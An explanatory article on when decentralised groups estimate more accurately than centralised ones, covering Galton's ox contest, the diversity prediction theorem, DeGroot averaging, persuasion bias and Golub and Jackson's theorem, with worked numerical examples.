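# Collective intelligence in networks: when and why decentralised groups estimate more accurately than centralised ones

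## What is a group estimate, and what makes a group centralised?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to reach better judgments than its members reach alone. Some researchers in economics, sociology and psychology study it by having each member of a group estimate a number, such as a firm's earnings next quarter, the number of sweets in a jar or the probability that a candidate wins. They then compare the average of the estimates with the true value. The average is often surprisingly accurate, which is known as the wisdom of crowds.

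People rarely estimate in isolation. Analysts read other analysts, and committee members hear the chair before they speak. Who hears whom affects how much weight each person's initial opinion has in what the group ends up believing. A group is decentralised when its members share that weight evenly, and centralised when one person or a few people hold most of it.

### Galton's ox

Discussions of group estimates usually start with a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess the dressed weight of a fat ox (its weight as butchered meat) and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, threw out thirteen as defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of less than one per cent.

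Both of those numbers are slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found from Galton's worksheets that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208. Galton had chosen the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He published the mean only after a reader wrote to the journal wishing for it. The mean was 1,197 pounds, the ox's exact weight.

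Individual competitors did much less well. A quarter of them guessed 1,162 pounds or less and another quarter 1,236 or more, so about half missed by at least 35 pounds. Galton likened the average competitor to the average voter, but Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that the great majority of entrants in such contests were probably butchers, farmers and other cattle men, who judged the weight of animals for a living. The contest is therefore good evidence that a group's average and its typical member can differ a great deal in accuracy, but weak evidence that the errors of uninformed people cancel out.

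### The error of the average and the average of the errors

The *group estimate* is the mean of the members' estimates, unless the median is specified. *Group error* is the distance between the group estimate and the true value. *Individual error* is the average distance between the members' estimates and the true value. In formulas, both errors use squared distances. *Diversity* is the variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from the group mean.

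An identity ties the three together:

group error = individual error − diversity

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they answer 80, 100 and 150. The mean is 110, so the squared group error is 10² = 100. The members' squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 966.7. Their squared distances from the mean are 900, 100 and 1,600, which average 866.7. The squared group error equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the mean (966.7 − 866.7 = 100).

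The identity holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the sum of two parts, their deviation from the group mean and the group mean's deviation from the truth. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero across the group because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Statisticians have long known the result, which the social scientist Scott Page named the *diversity prediction theorem*. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, treats it as a special case of the Pythagorean theorem. For Galton's ox the group error is zero, so individual error and diversity both equal the square of 61.9 pounds, the standard deviation that Wallis cites.

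Variance is never negative, so the squared error of a group's mean can never exceed the average squared error of its members. But one wild guess can inflate that average, so the mean can still be less accurate than most members. If three people answer 100, 100 and 160 and the truth is 100, the mean of 120 is worse than two of the three answers. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, compared the mean with individual forecasts in almost ten thousand sets from professional economists. The mean beat most of the forecasters in fewer than 70% of cases, and beat all of them in fewer than 2%. At least for economists, the second figure is far too low to support the claim in *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) that the average of a large independent group is typically more accurate than any member's estimate.

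### What the identity leaves open

With its minus sign in front of diversity, the theorem seems to imply that a group which loses diversity must lose accuracy. It implies nothing of the kind, because the same estimates determine both terms on the right, and anything that changes one will usually change the other. Suppose the three people who said 80, 100 and 150 talk until they all agree. Diversity falls from 866.7 to zero whatever they agree on, but the errors depend entirely on where they settle:

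| Estimates | Group error | Individual error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 100, 150 (before talking) | 100 | 966.7 | 866.7 |
| all at 110, the initial mean | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| all at 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all at 150 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |

Adding diversity doesn't reliably make a group's estimate more accurate. Romaniega gives an example with two estimates in which diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared group error grows more than fortyfold. In the economists' forecasts of gross domestic product, Reia and Fontanari found that diversity and group error tended to rise together. The spread of opinion is therefore not a simple gauge of how far to trust the average. This pattern shouldn't count as evidence that diversity does harm, though, because a quarter that is hard to predict will both spread out the forecasts and make their mean less accurate.

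The identity is more useful for following a group over time. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, subtract the "before" version from the "after" version and get:

change in individual error = change in group error + change in diversity

When people become more alike, the last term is negative, so individual error always rises less, or falls more, than group error. Individual error can even fall while group error rises. If people converge completely, individual error rises only when group error rises by more than the initial diversity. This happens in the table when the group agrees on 150: group error rises by 2,400 and diversity falls by 866.7, so individual error rises by 1,533.3. Groups usually do converge. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 experimental trials, each with one group working on one question, and diversity fell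 in 90% of them.

A claim that communication "improves accuracy" can mean that individual estimates become more accurate or that the group estimate does. A study that measures only individual error may report an improvement even when the group estimate has moved away from the truth.

### Who sees whom, and who counts

The estimate a group settles on depends on whose opinions carry weight, which researchers describe using two networks. The *communication network* shows who can see whose estimates. The *influence network* shows how much weight each person gives to their own estimate and to everyone else's when revising. Each person's weights add up to 1, and the weight they give their own estimate is their *self-weight*.

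People must see an estimate before they can give it weight, but they may see it and ignore it. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) gives the example of an ordinary committee, where everyone hears everyone else but some members are more persuasive than others.

A member's *influence weight* is the share that their initial estimate has in the later group estimate. We can calculate it from the influence network and an assumption about how people revise their estimates. The usual assumption is naive averaging, in which people repeatedly take a weighted average of current beliefs. With equal weights, the group that began at 80, 100 and 150 stays at 110. If the person who said 150 has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the group estimate becomes 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.6 × 150 = 126.

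The most centralised communication network is the *star*, in which one central person has a tie to everyone and the others have a tie only to that person. Research on such networks goes back to the late 1940s, when Alex Bavelas and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how small groups solved problems over different communication networks. They reported that centrality affected efficiency, satisfaction and whom people saw as the leader. Later experiments often contradicted one another, and researchers introduced many competing measures of centrality. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, tried to resolve this confusion, and researchers can still use the resulting score to describe how centralised a whole network is.

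The simplest version starts from each person's *degree*, the number of others to whom they have a direct tie. Take the highest degree in the network, subtract each member's degree from it, and add up the differences. Then divide by the largest total that a network of that size could produce:

centralisation = Σ (highest degree − degree of member *i*) ÷ [(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)]

Here *n* is the number of people. The denominator is the total for a star, in which the centre has *n* − 1 ties and each of the other *n* − 1 people has one and so contributes a difference of *n* − 2. Freeman showed that adding, removing or moving a tie only makes this total smaller. In a star of five people, the total and the maximum are both 4 × 3 = 12, so the score is 1.

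In a ring of five, everyone has two ties, so all the differences are zero and the score is 0. The score is also 0 when everyone is tied to everyone, because only inequality affects it. Other shapes fall in between, and their scores depend on the measure. Five people in a chain score 2/12, or 0.17, when we count ties, but about 0.42 when we count how often each person is on the shortest path between two others. The star scores 1 and the network with equal ties scores 0 on both measures, which is one reason they make a clear comparison.

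Freeman's score describes only the communication network. Pilgrim and Becker measure the centralisation of influence by the coefficient of variation of the influence weights, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as influence becomes concentrated in one person.

The two measures can give opposite results. In a ring of five people, everyone has two ties, so Freeman's score is 0. But if four of them keep averaging the estimates they see and the fifth never changes theirs, the four will gradually move to the fifth person's estimate, and that person ends up with all the influence. This matters when interpreting experiments, because experimenters can assign people's ties but not how stubborn they are.

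### Two meanings of "centralised"

So far "centralised" has meant that one member's initial belief has an outsized share in the group estimate. People also use the word for something nearly opposite, an arrangement in which a single processor receives and combines everybody's data. Galton's averaging of the guesses on 787 cards was centralised in this second sense, but influence was not concentrated at all, because each guess had a weight of 1/787 in the mean.

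Becker calls research on this kind of pooling the study of "collected intelligence", in which an outsider gathers separate opinions and looks for the best formula to combine them. In its ideal form the pool receives everything the members know and weights it correctly. No network of the same people could then beat it except by luck, since the processor could always copy whatever combination the network would have produced. Showing that decentralised groups do better than an ideal pool is thus a hopeless task, and the research doesn't attempt it. The comparison that matters is with groups in which influence is concentrated in one member. (Real pools are another matter. A plain mean ignores who is well informed, and a group whose members talk might conceivably improve on it.)

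From here on, a group is centralised to the extent that its final answer comes from one person's initial estimate. A star network can look decentralised as well as centralised, because the person at its centre sees everyone's estimate. But everyone else also sees the central person's estimate, so it can influence the whole group.

### The case for keeping people apart

Galton remarked that the judgments in Plymouth were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". A century later, the journalist James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with the same ox, and many researchers inspired by the book assumed that crowds are wise only if their members make up their minds independently. Crooked Timber's *Collective Wisdom* (2011) objected that Surowiecki had concentrated on guesses that do not influence one another, which is far from the only way for a crowd to be intelligent. But that same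 year, a laboratory experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues appeared to support the independence view.

Statistical theory supports this view. If each estimate is the truth plus a random error that leans neither way, and the errors are independent, then the typical error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the group's size. If individuals are typically off by 62 pounds, the mean of 787 estimates would be off by about 2 pounds. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the mean would be off by nearly 20 pounds, and adding more people would barely reduce that. Talking can create such correlations. Becker notes, however, that shared biases make it doubtful that errors lean neither way, even among people who have never met.

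The diversity theorem supplied a second argument, that influence makes people more alike, which reduces diversity and so must raise group error. Becker replies that this holds only if individual error stays the same, and influence changes individual error too. The second row of the table above is a counterexample. Everyone moves to the initial mean, so all diversity disappears, but the group estimate stays the same and individual error falls from 966.7 to 100. Isolating the members would not have made the group estimate more accurate, and it would have prevented them from learning anything, which is a serious drawback whenever people must act on their own estimates.

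Some of the best-known warnings about influence involve unequal influence. In Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model of herding, people choose one after another and see the earlier choices, so if the first person has a misleading private signal, they can lead everyone astray. Becker observes that the first person has more influence than the rest. If that reading is right, people who hold the independence view may have blamed communication for errors that concentrated influence caused. This leaves open whether people can see one another's estimates without making the group less accurate if they all have roughly equal influence.

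## How does a central person pull everyone's estimate?

The effect of unequal influence depends on how people revise their estimates. Most of the theory assumes naive averaging, following a model the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) traces the model's roots to measures of prestige that sociologists devised in the 1950s. If people really do revise their estimates this way, simple arithmetic shows how much each person's initial estimate counts.

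### The rule

Write *w*ᵢⱼ for the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*'s estimate. The weight matrix is a table of these numbers with one row per person, so each row adds up to 1, and it describes the influence network completely. In each round, everyone revises at the same moment:

new estimate of person *i* = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ × current estimate of person *j*

They then do it again, with the new estimates and the old weights.

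Suppose five people form a star and the true value is 100. The central person's initial estimate is 70, and the other four start at 90, 100, 110 and 130, so the mean is correct. Everyone gives their own estimate a weight of 1/2. The outer four see only the central person's estimate, so they give it the other 1/2. The central person gives 1/8 to each of the other four estimates.

| | Centre | Outer four | Group mean |
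|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 90, 100, 110, 130 | 100 |
| After round 1 | 88.75 | 80, 85, 90, 100 | 88.75 |
| After round 2 | 88.75 | 84.4, 86.9, 89.4, 94.4 | 88.75 |
| Long run | 88.75 | all at 88.75 | 88.75 |

(The numbers in this example, and in the other star and ring examples in this section, follow by arithmetic from DeGroot's rule. They come from no experiment or published paper.)

In the first round, each outer person moves halfway to 70, and the central person moves halfway to the others' average of 107.5. Four estimates fall and one rises, which lowers the group mean by 11.25.

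If the same five people are arranged in a ring, each gives a weight of 1/2 to their own estimate and 1/4 to each of their two neighbours' estimates. The mean stays at 100 in every round, and everyone's estimate converges on 100. Each person receives as much weight as they give, so every initial estimate keeps its one-fifth share.

The star raises the squared group error from 0 to 126.6. A typical member's squared error still falls, from 400 to 126.6, because the initial estimates were so far apart, but in the ring it would have fallen to zero. The mean in this example also starts at the true value, so any pull makes it less accurate. If the true value had been 90, the same pull would have reduced the distance between the group estimate and the truth from 10 to 1.25.

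### Why people converge, and when they don't

A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the group's highest estimate never rises and its lowest never falls. If everyone listens to everyone else, at least indirectly, then at least one person with the lowest estimate is listening to someone with a higher one and will move up. The gap between the extremes normally closes over time. But two cliques that ignore each other can settle on different estimates.

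Linked groups can also fail to settle. If two people start at 80 and 120 and each adopts the other's estimate every round, they will swap numbers forever. The star has the same problem when nobody gives any weight to their own estimate. In the example above, the central person would move to 107.5 and the outer four to 70, and in the next round they would swap estimates.

A linked group always converges if the lengths of its loops of attention, such as "A listens to B, who listens to A", have no common divisor greater than 1. Without self-weights, every loop in a star has an even number of steps, which allows the swapping. A single person who gives some weight to their own estimate is enough to stop it, because this creates a loop of one step. Groups can also converge without self-weights. Golub and Jackson give an example of three people who all ignore their own estimates but still converge,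 because their loops have two and three steps.

### Where influence weights come from

The number a group converges on is always a weighted average of the initial estimates. After one round, each person holds a weighted average of those estimates. After two rounds, each holds a weighted average of those averages, which is still a weighted average of the initial estimates but with different weights. When everyone agrees, the weights are the same for everyone, and these are the members' influence weights.

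One way to find a person's influence weight is to set their starting estimate to 1 and everyone else's to 0, then see where the group ends up. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, three people start with estimates of 1, 0 and 0. Their estimates are 1/3, 1/2 and 0 after one round, and 5/18, 5/12 and 1/8 after two. In the long run all three reach 3/11, so the first person has about 27% of the influence.

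There is also a shortcut. A group that has already done one round of averaging will end up at the same number as if we had started counting a round earlier. The influence weights must therefore give the same answer whether we apply them to the estimates before the round or after it. This is true only if, for every person *j*,

influence of *j* = Σᵢ influence of *i* × *w*ᵢⱼ

Each listener adds to a person's influence by an amount equal to the listener's own influence multiplied by the weight they give that person. A person's influence is the sum of these amounts, including one from themselves if they give weight to their own estimate. A person is therefore influential if influential people listen to them. A set of influence values that satisfies these sums for everyone is called an eigenvector of the matrix. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, uses a closely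 related calculation.

Counting listeners can therefore be misleading. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, describe a group of four in which people give equal weight to themselves and everyone they hear. Call them A, B, C and D:

| Person | Listens to | Heard by | Influence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | B, C, D | 38% |
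| B | A, C | C | 7% |
| C | A, B, D | B, D | 19% |
| D | A, C | A, C | 36% |

C and D each have two listeners, but D has nearly twice as much influence. This is because A, the most influential of the four, listens only to D and gives D half their weight. A alone contributes 19 percentage points of D's influence, as much as C has in total.

Counting does work in one important case. Suppose that all ties are mutual, everyone gives their neighbours equal weight, and all self-weights are the same. Then

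influence of a person = their number of ties ÷ the sum of everyone's numbers of ties

To see why, suppose that everyone's ties add up to 8 and each person starts with 1/8 of the influence for every tie they have. A person with three ties, for example, starts with 3/8. Leaving self-weight aside, everyone passes 1/8 along each of their ties and receives 1/8 back along it. They end up with what they started with, so the condition holds. In a chain of five people, the two at the ends have weights of 1/8 and the three in the middle have 1/4. In a ring of five, where the ties add up to 10, everyone has 1/5. In the star, the central person has four of the eight, or 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. With the star's initial estimates, these weights give 0.5 × 70 + 0.125 × (90 + 100 + 110 + 130) = 88.75, as before.

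### The centre of a large star

In a star of *n* people, the central person has *n* − 1 ties, as many as all the others combined. The central person's long-run influence weight is therefore 1/2, whatever the size of the group. In a star of forty, each of the others has a weight of 1/78, so the central person's initial estimate counts 39 times as much as anyone else's.

Golub and Jackson solve a more general star, in which the central person may have a different self-weight from the others. If each outer person gives the centre a weight of *a*, and the central person gives a total weight of *b* to all the others, then

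influence of the central person = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The centre's influence depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, not on the size of the group. If the outer people each give the centre a weight of just 1% and the central person gives 1% to all of them together, the centre still gets half the influence, although the group takes much longer to reach that point. A central person can't easily avoid this by listening more. In a star of forty people, an equal share of the influence would be 1/40. Even if the central person ignored their own estimate, each of the others would have to give them a weight of no more than about 2.6% to keep their influence down to that share.

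The cost to accuracy is easy to calculate if people's errors are independent, equally variable and lean neither way. The variance of a weighted average is then one person's error variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. For a plain mean of *m* people, the sum is 1/*m*. A group with unequal weights is therefore as accurate, on average, as a plain mean of this many independent people:

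effective number of people = 1 ÷ Σ (influence weight)²

For the star of forty, the sum is 0.5² + 39 × (1/78)² ≈ 0.256, so the effective number is 3.9, and the group's estimate is about as accurate as the plain mean of four independent estimates. For a star of any size the effective number is 4(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 3.2 for five people and never reaches 4. If forty of Galton's visitors had independent errors of typically 62 pounds, their plain mean would typically be off by about 10 pounds. If they first reached agreement in a star, their shared estimate would typically be off by about 31 pounds.

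These are long-run figures, and real groups may revise only once or twice. After one revision, a person's influence weight is the total weight that everyone gives them, including themselves, divided by the size of the group. For realistic self-weights we can turn to an online experiment in which Becker and colleagues showed people the average of their neighbours' estimates. Self-weights averaged 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second, counting only the four-fifths or so of revisions that landed between a person's own estimate and their neighbours' average. If everyone in a star of forty had exactly these self-weights, the central person's influence would grow as follows:

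| | Central person's weight | Each other person's weight | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 0.025 | 0.025 | 40 |
| After one revision | 0.38 | 0.016 | 6.6 |
| After two revisions | 0.44 | 0.014 | 4.9 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.013 | 3.9 |

In a group of 40, for example, the central person's initial estimate has a weight of (0.63 + 39 × 0.37) ÷ 40 ≈ 0.38 in the group's average after the first revision. Most of the distortion happens in this revision, even though people give their own opinions almost two-thirds of the weight, because 39 people all move towards the same number.

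The effective number describes what happens on average over many questions. On any one question, the pull also depends on where the central person starts. Pilgrim and Becker derive an exact formula for it:

change in group mean = standard deviation of the initial estimates × centralisation × correlation between influence and initial estimate

Centralisation here is the coefficient of variation of the influence weights. In the star of five, the standard deviation is 20, the centralisation is 0.75 and the correlation is −0.75. The correlation is negative because the influential person started low. The product of the three is −11.25, which is the drop in the table. If the correlation is zero, even a very centralised group keeps its initial mean. In a star, the correlation is zero when the central person's initial estimate equals the average of the others'.

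### Counting the same information twice

The central person has no special authority in these examples, and nobody believes they know more than anyone else. Part of their influence comes from a mistake everyone makes, which DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call *persuasion bias* in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. People fail to allow for repetition, so when information comes back to them by another path, they count it again as if it were new. As a result, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are.

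The first round of averaging can be rational. If errors are independent and everyone is equally reliable, people should give equal weight to every estimate they see, including their own. In *Game on*, Pedersen places the problem in the later rounds, when the same information may come back to people many times.

Suppose the five people in the star start with these ideal weights. The outer four still give 1/2 to themselves and 1/2 to the centre, but the central person, who sees five estimates, now gives 1/5 to each. After one round, the central person holds 100, the mean of all five. This is the best estimate possible from what the group knows, so the central person should now stop listening. The outer four hold 80, 85, 90 and 100, and the central person's original 70 has half the weight in each of these estimates. A naive central person treats them as four new opinions and averages them with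 the 100, which lowers the central estimate to 91. The group eventually settles at about 93.1, and the central person's initial estimate has a weight of 5/13, or 38%. This is less than 1/2 because the central person listens more than in the first example, but it is still far more than an equal share of 1/5.

The outer people could have avoided the error too, by copying the central person's 100 if they knew it was the average of all five estimates. The whole group would then have had the right answer after two rounds. A star can therefore pool information very well if its members understand how it works, but it fails here because they keep averaging mechanically. In a larger, more complex network, people would have to know who had heard what from whom to correct for repetition, and Golub and Jackson consider fully rational learning infeasible there.

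Double counting does no harm in the ring, because everyone's estimate gets repeated equally often. Brandts and colleagues restate a theorem by DeMarzo and colleagues that covers both the ring and the star. When people start out equally reliable and average in this way, the group reaches the best possible estimate if and only if the weights each person receives, including their self-weight, add up to 1. In the star with ideal first-round weights, the central person receives a total of 2.2 and each of the others receives 0.7.

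### Stubborn people

A person in a ring who never revises ends up with all the influence, as in the earlier example. Stubbornness, meaning a high self-weight, has a similar but milder effect. Suppose one person in the ring of five has a self-weight of 0.9 while the others stay at 0.5. In every round, the neighbours move part of the way towards the stubborn person, who hardly moves towards them. The neighbours' new estimates then influence the rest of the ring, so over many rounds the others move more than the stubborn person does.

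If ties are mutual and people divide the rest of their weight equally among their neighbours, the condition for influence weights gives a simple result:

influence is proportional to number of ties ÷ (1 − self-weight)

The stubborn person scores 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 and each of the others scores 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. The stubborn person's influence weight is 20/36, or 56%, which is more than the centre of the star had. If the stubborn person is the one who starts at 70, the ring ends up at 86.7, further from the truth than the star's 88.75. If the centre of the star were also stubborn, with a self-weight of 0.9 compared with 0.5 for the others, the centre's influence weight would be 83%.

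A stubborn person gains influence more slowly than a central one. After one revision, the stubborn person in the ring has an influence weight of 0.28, compared with 0.5 for the centre of the star. A stubborn person's influence also depends much more on group size. In a ring of forty with the same self-weights, the stubborn person's long-run weight is about 0.11, and they would need a self-weight of about 0.987 to match a star's central person.

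Pilgrim and Becker note that when everyone in a network has the same number of ties and sees only other people's estimates, some people have more influence than others only because they are more stubborn. Whether this improves the group's estimate depends on whether the stubborn people tend to be more accurate.

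## When does a large group of naive averagers reach the truth?

A ring's shared estimate becomes more accurate with every person who joins, but a star's stays less accurate than the average of four independent estimates, however many people join. Golub and Jackson showed that whether a network's accuracy behaves like the ring's or the star's depends on the largest influence weight in the group.

### The theorem

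The theorem is about growing groups, so it starts with a sequence of networks, one for each size *n*. In each network, people average until they agree. We then ask where their shared estimate goes as *n* increases. Golub and Jackson make four assumptions about the initial estimates:

- They are independent of one another.
- Each is correct on average, so its error leans neither way.
- All of them lie within a fixed range.
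- Each has a variance of at least some fixed positive amount.

Otherwise the estimates can differ, and some people can be far more reliable than others. Under these assumptions,

everyone's final estimate converges to the truth as *n* grows **if and only if** the largest influence weight converges to 0.

Here, a group converges to the truth if, for any margin of error, however small, the chance that anyone's final estimate falls outside it goes to zero as the group grows.

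The fourth assumption rules out a member who knows the answer, because a group could give that person all the influence and still be right. The theorem needs this assumption only for its "only if" half.

### Why the largest weight decides

The final estimate is a weighted average of independent initial estimates, so its variance is the sum of each person's variance times the square of their influence weight. Write *s*ᵢ for the influence weights and *s*ₘₐₓ for the largest. No *s*ᵢ² can exceed *s*ₘₐₓ × *s*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If no one's variance is above *V*, then

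variance of the final estimate ≤ *V* × Σ *s*ᵢ² ≤ *V* × *s*ₘₐₓ × Σ *s*ᵢ = *V* × *s*ₘₐₓ

As the largest weight approaches zero, the variance of the final estimate also approaches zero. Because the estimate is correct on average, it converges to the truth.

For the converse, suppose one person's weight never falls below 10%, however large the group. That person's error then adds at least 0.1² = 1% of its variance to the variance of the final estimate. The other members' errors can't be relied on to cancel it because they are independent of it.

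If everyone is equally reliable, the same reasoning puts limits on the effective number of people:

1 ÷ *s*ₘₐₓ ≤ effective number ≤ 1 ÷ *s*ₘₐₓ²

For the star, where the largest weight is 1/2, the effective number has to be between 2 and 4.

### Counting ties

When all ties are mutual and equally weighted, each member's influence is proportional to their number of ties. The condition then simplifies: the largest number of ties any member has, divided by the sum of all members' tie counts, must approach zero as the group grows. This fraction is 1/*n* in a ring of *n* members, so it approaches zero, but in a star it is always 1/2.

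Many real networks have several fairly popular members instead of one star. Suppose 10,000 people form 100 clusters of 100. Each cluster has a hub with a tie to its other 99 members, and the hubs form a ring among themselves. A hub has 101 ties and everyone else has one, so a hub has 101 times as much influence as an ordinary member, but that is still only about 0.5% of the total. With ten clusters of 1,000, each hub has about 5%. (The figures below follow by arithmetic from the formulas above and assume equally reliable people with equal self-weights.)

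| Network of 10,000 people | Largest influence weight | Effective number | As the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.01% | 10,000 | reaches the truth |
| 100 hubs | 0.5% | 388 | reaches the truth if the number of hubs grows too |
| 10 hubs | 5% | 40 | stays at about 40 if there are always ten hubs |
| Star | 50% | 4 | stays just under 4 |

The theorem sets a much weaker condition than the result of DeMarzo and colleagues, under which a group of equally reliable people reaches the best possible estimate only if all its members have equal influence. A growing network can approach the truth while wasting a larger and larger share of what its members know. The network with 100 hubs is already far from equal influence, with an effective number of 388, or almost 4% of its 10,000 members. If it grows to a million people with 1,000 hubs, its effective number rises to about 4,000, so its estimate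 keeps getting better, but 4,000 is only 0.4% of its members.

### Prominent groups

People can also concentrate their attention on a small group. Golub and Jackson call a group *prominent* if everyone outside it gives its members at least some fixed combined weight, either directly or through other people over several rounds. If a society keeps growing and a prominent group within it doesn't, the society fails to reach the truth.

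The reason is that listeners pass on their own influence in proportion to the weight they give. Suppose everyone outside the group gives it a total weight of at least *p*. Then

influence of the group ≥ *p* × (1 − influence of the group)

and so the group's influence is at least *p*/(1 + *p*). If everyone in a country gives a total weight of 10% to the same five commentators, the commentators have at least 9.1% of the influence. Even if they share it equally, the effective number can't exceed 605, whether the country has a million people or a hundred million.

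The economists Bala and Goyal had already studied a similar problem in *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), where people repeatedly choose between two actions and see how the choices of some others turn out. Suppose everyone knows that one action succeeds half the time. The other is new and succeeds 60% of the time, but nobody knows whether it is better or worse. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and each sees the results of their two neighbours and of five people whom everybody watches, the "royal family". At the start everyone is between 50% and 69% sure that the new action is better, so everyone tries it.

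If all five royals fail on this first try (a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%), everyone sees five failures and at most three successes nearby, which is enough to make them all go back to the old action. Using the old action gives them no information about the new one, so they never try the new one again. Infinitely many people have just tried the better action and 60% of them succeeded, but each person saw only a few results, most of them from the same five people. Without the extra links to the royal family, this society would settle on the better action with certainty.

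People in Bala and Goyal's model learn from the results of each other's actions instead of averaging opinions, so a few enthusiasts who keep trying the new action whatever happens can keep the society from settling on the wrong one. A stubborn person among naive averagers, by contrast, produces no new evidence and only pulls the others towards one noisy estimate. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) constructed a network with a royal family in which even rational, strategic people can fail to learn if no one's private information is overwhelmingly strong.

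### A leader who doesn't look like one

Learning can fail even when nobody gets much direct attention. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line and each gives most of their weight, say 3/4, to the person in front and the rest to the person behind. The first person, who has nobody in front, keeps the 3/4, and the last person keeps the 1/4.

Each person in the line ends up with three times the influence of the person behind, so in a long line the first has 2/3 of all the influence, the second 2/9 and the third 2/27. The effective number is about 2, so this line is even worse than a star. This concentration is hard to see from the direct weights, because everyone in the middle receives a total weight of exactly 1 and the first person receives only 1.5, half from themselves and half from the one other person who listens to them. It arises because opinions pass backwards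 along the line over many steps, so what reaches the people at the back has come mostly from the front.

### Balance and dispersion

Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee that a growing society reaches the truth.

*Balance* limits how lopsided attention can be. The weight that a small group receives from everyone else, divided by the weight it gives them, must stay below some fixed bound. This must hold for all groups up to a certain size, which must grow with the society but can do so very slowly. The star violates balance because the centre receives weight from everybody but can give a total of at most 1. The line satisfies it. For example, however long the line is, the first ten people receive 3/4 from the person behind them and give 1/4 back, a ratio of 3.

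*Dispersion* requires even small groups, once they are above some minimum size, to give at least a fixed amount of weight to any set of people that makes up nearly the whole society. The line violates this condition because the first ten people give weight to only one outsider, the eleventh, and ignore everyone else.

To see why balance and dispersion are enough, suppose a few people kept a lasting share of the influence as the society grew. That influence would have to come from the people who listen to them. Each person outside the group has very little influence to pass on, and balance limits how much weight outsiders can give the group. The group's members can't keep their influence by listening only to each other, because dispersion requires them to give some weight to the rest of society. Their share of the influence would therefore shrink towards zero.

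The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A ring violates dispersion because the people in any stretch of it listen to only two people outside it, one at each end, but it gives everyone equal influence and reaches the truth. Golub and Jackson acknowledge that the conditions can be hard to check for a given sequence of networks. When ties are mutual and equally weighted, it is much easier to count each person's ties.

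### Quick agreement is no sign of accuracy

A group that agrees quickly may look as if it has found the answer. In this model, how fast people agree and how accurate they are have no necessary connection, and Golub and Jackson show this with four simple societies:

| | Accurate in a large group | Inaccurate in a large group |
|---|---|---|
| Agree at once | everyone gives everyone equal weight | everyone adopts one person's estimate |
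| Agree slowly | everyone keeps nearly all the weight on their own estimate and spreads the rest equally | everyone keeps nearly all the weight on their own estimate and gives the rest to one person |

With a self-weight of 99%, disagreement in either of the slow societies takes about 69 rounds to halve.

A group's accuracy depends on how influence is shared among its members, but how quickly they agree depends mainly on whether opinions can travel freely between its parts. Factions with few links between them therefore take a long time to agree, and a ring is slow for a similar reason. With self-weights of 1/2, disagreement halves every round in a star of forty people, while disagreement between opposite sides of a ring of forty takes about 112 rounds to halve. People who want a quick consensus may therefore prefer the star, although a network in which everyone hears everyone is also fast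 and gives them equal influence.

### Groups of forty, and a few rounds of talk

For a committee of forty, the bounds on the effective number are more useful than the theorem. If the members are equally reliable and the most influential one has 10% of the influence, the committee's estimate is about as good as the mean of somewhere between 10 and 40 independent people. The theorem can't be used to judge whether 10% is too much, because it describes only the limit as a group grows, and every finite group has a largest influence weight above zero.

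The influence weights in the theorem are also long-run weights, and most groups stop talking well before their estimates settle. *Finite-Time Influence Systems and the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2019) proves that staying accurate after a limited number of rounds is a different property from staying accurate in the long run. Simple examples show that a group can have either property without the other. In a line of 1,000 people, the first person's estimate can reach at most 11 people (including the first) in ten rounds, so it has at most 1.1% of the weight in the group mean. The group could be quite accurate if it stopped then, even though it would eventually go wrong if it continued.

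The reverse can happen in a town where half the people adopt a newspaper columnist's opinion each round, while the columnist and the other half average their opinions with one another. After one round, the columnist's initial opinion has about half the weight in the town's mean. After two rounds it has almost none, because the readers have now adopted the columnist's updated opinion, which is an average over half the town.

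There is a more basic limitation. If everyone is equally reliable and errors lean neither way, no set of influence weights can do better on average than equal ones. The best thing that talking can do for the group estimate is leave it as accurate as the simple mean of what people thought beforehand. Individuals gain a great deal, since each of them ends up with the group's estimate in place of their own. But the theorem can explain only how centralisation harms a group estimate, and not how discussion could improve it. (If everyone's errors lean the same way, even a group with perfectly equal influence will converge on the wrong number.)

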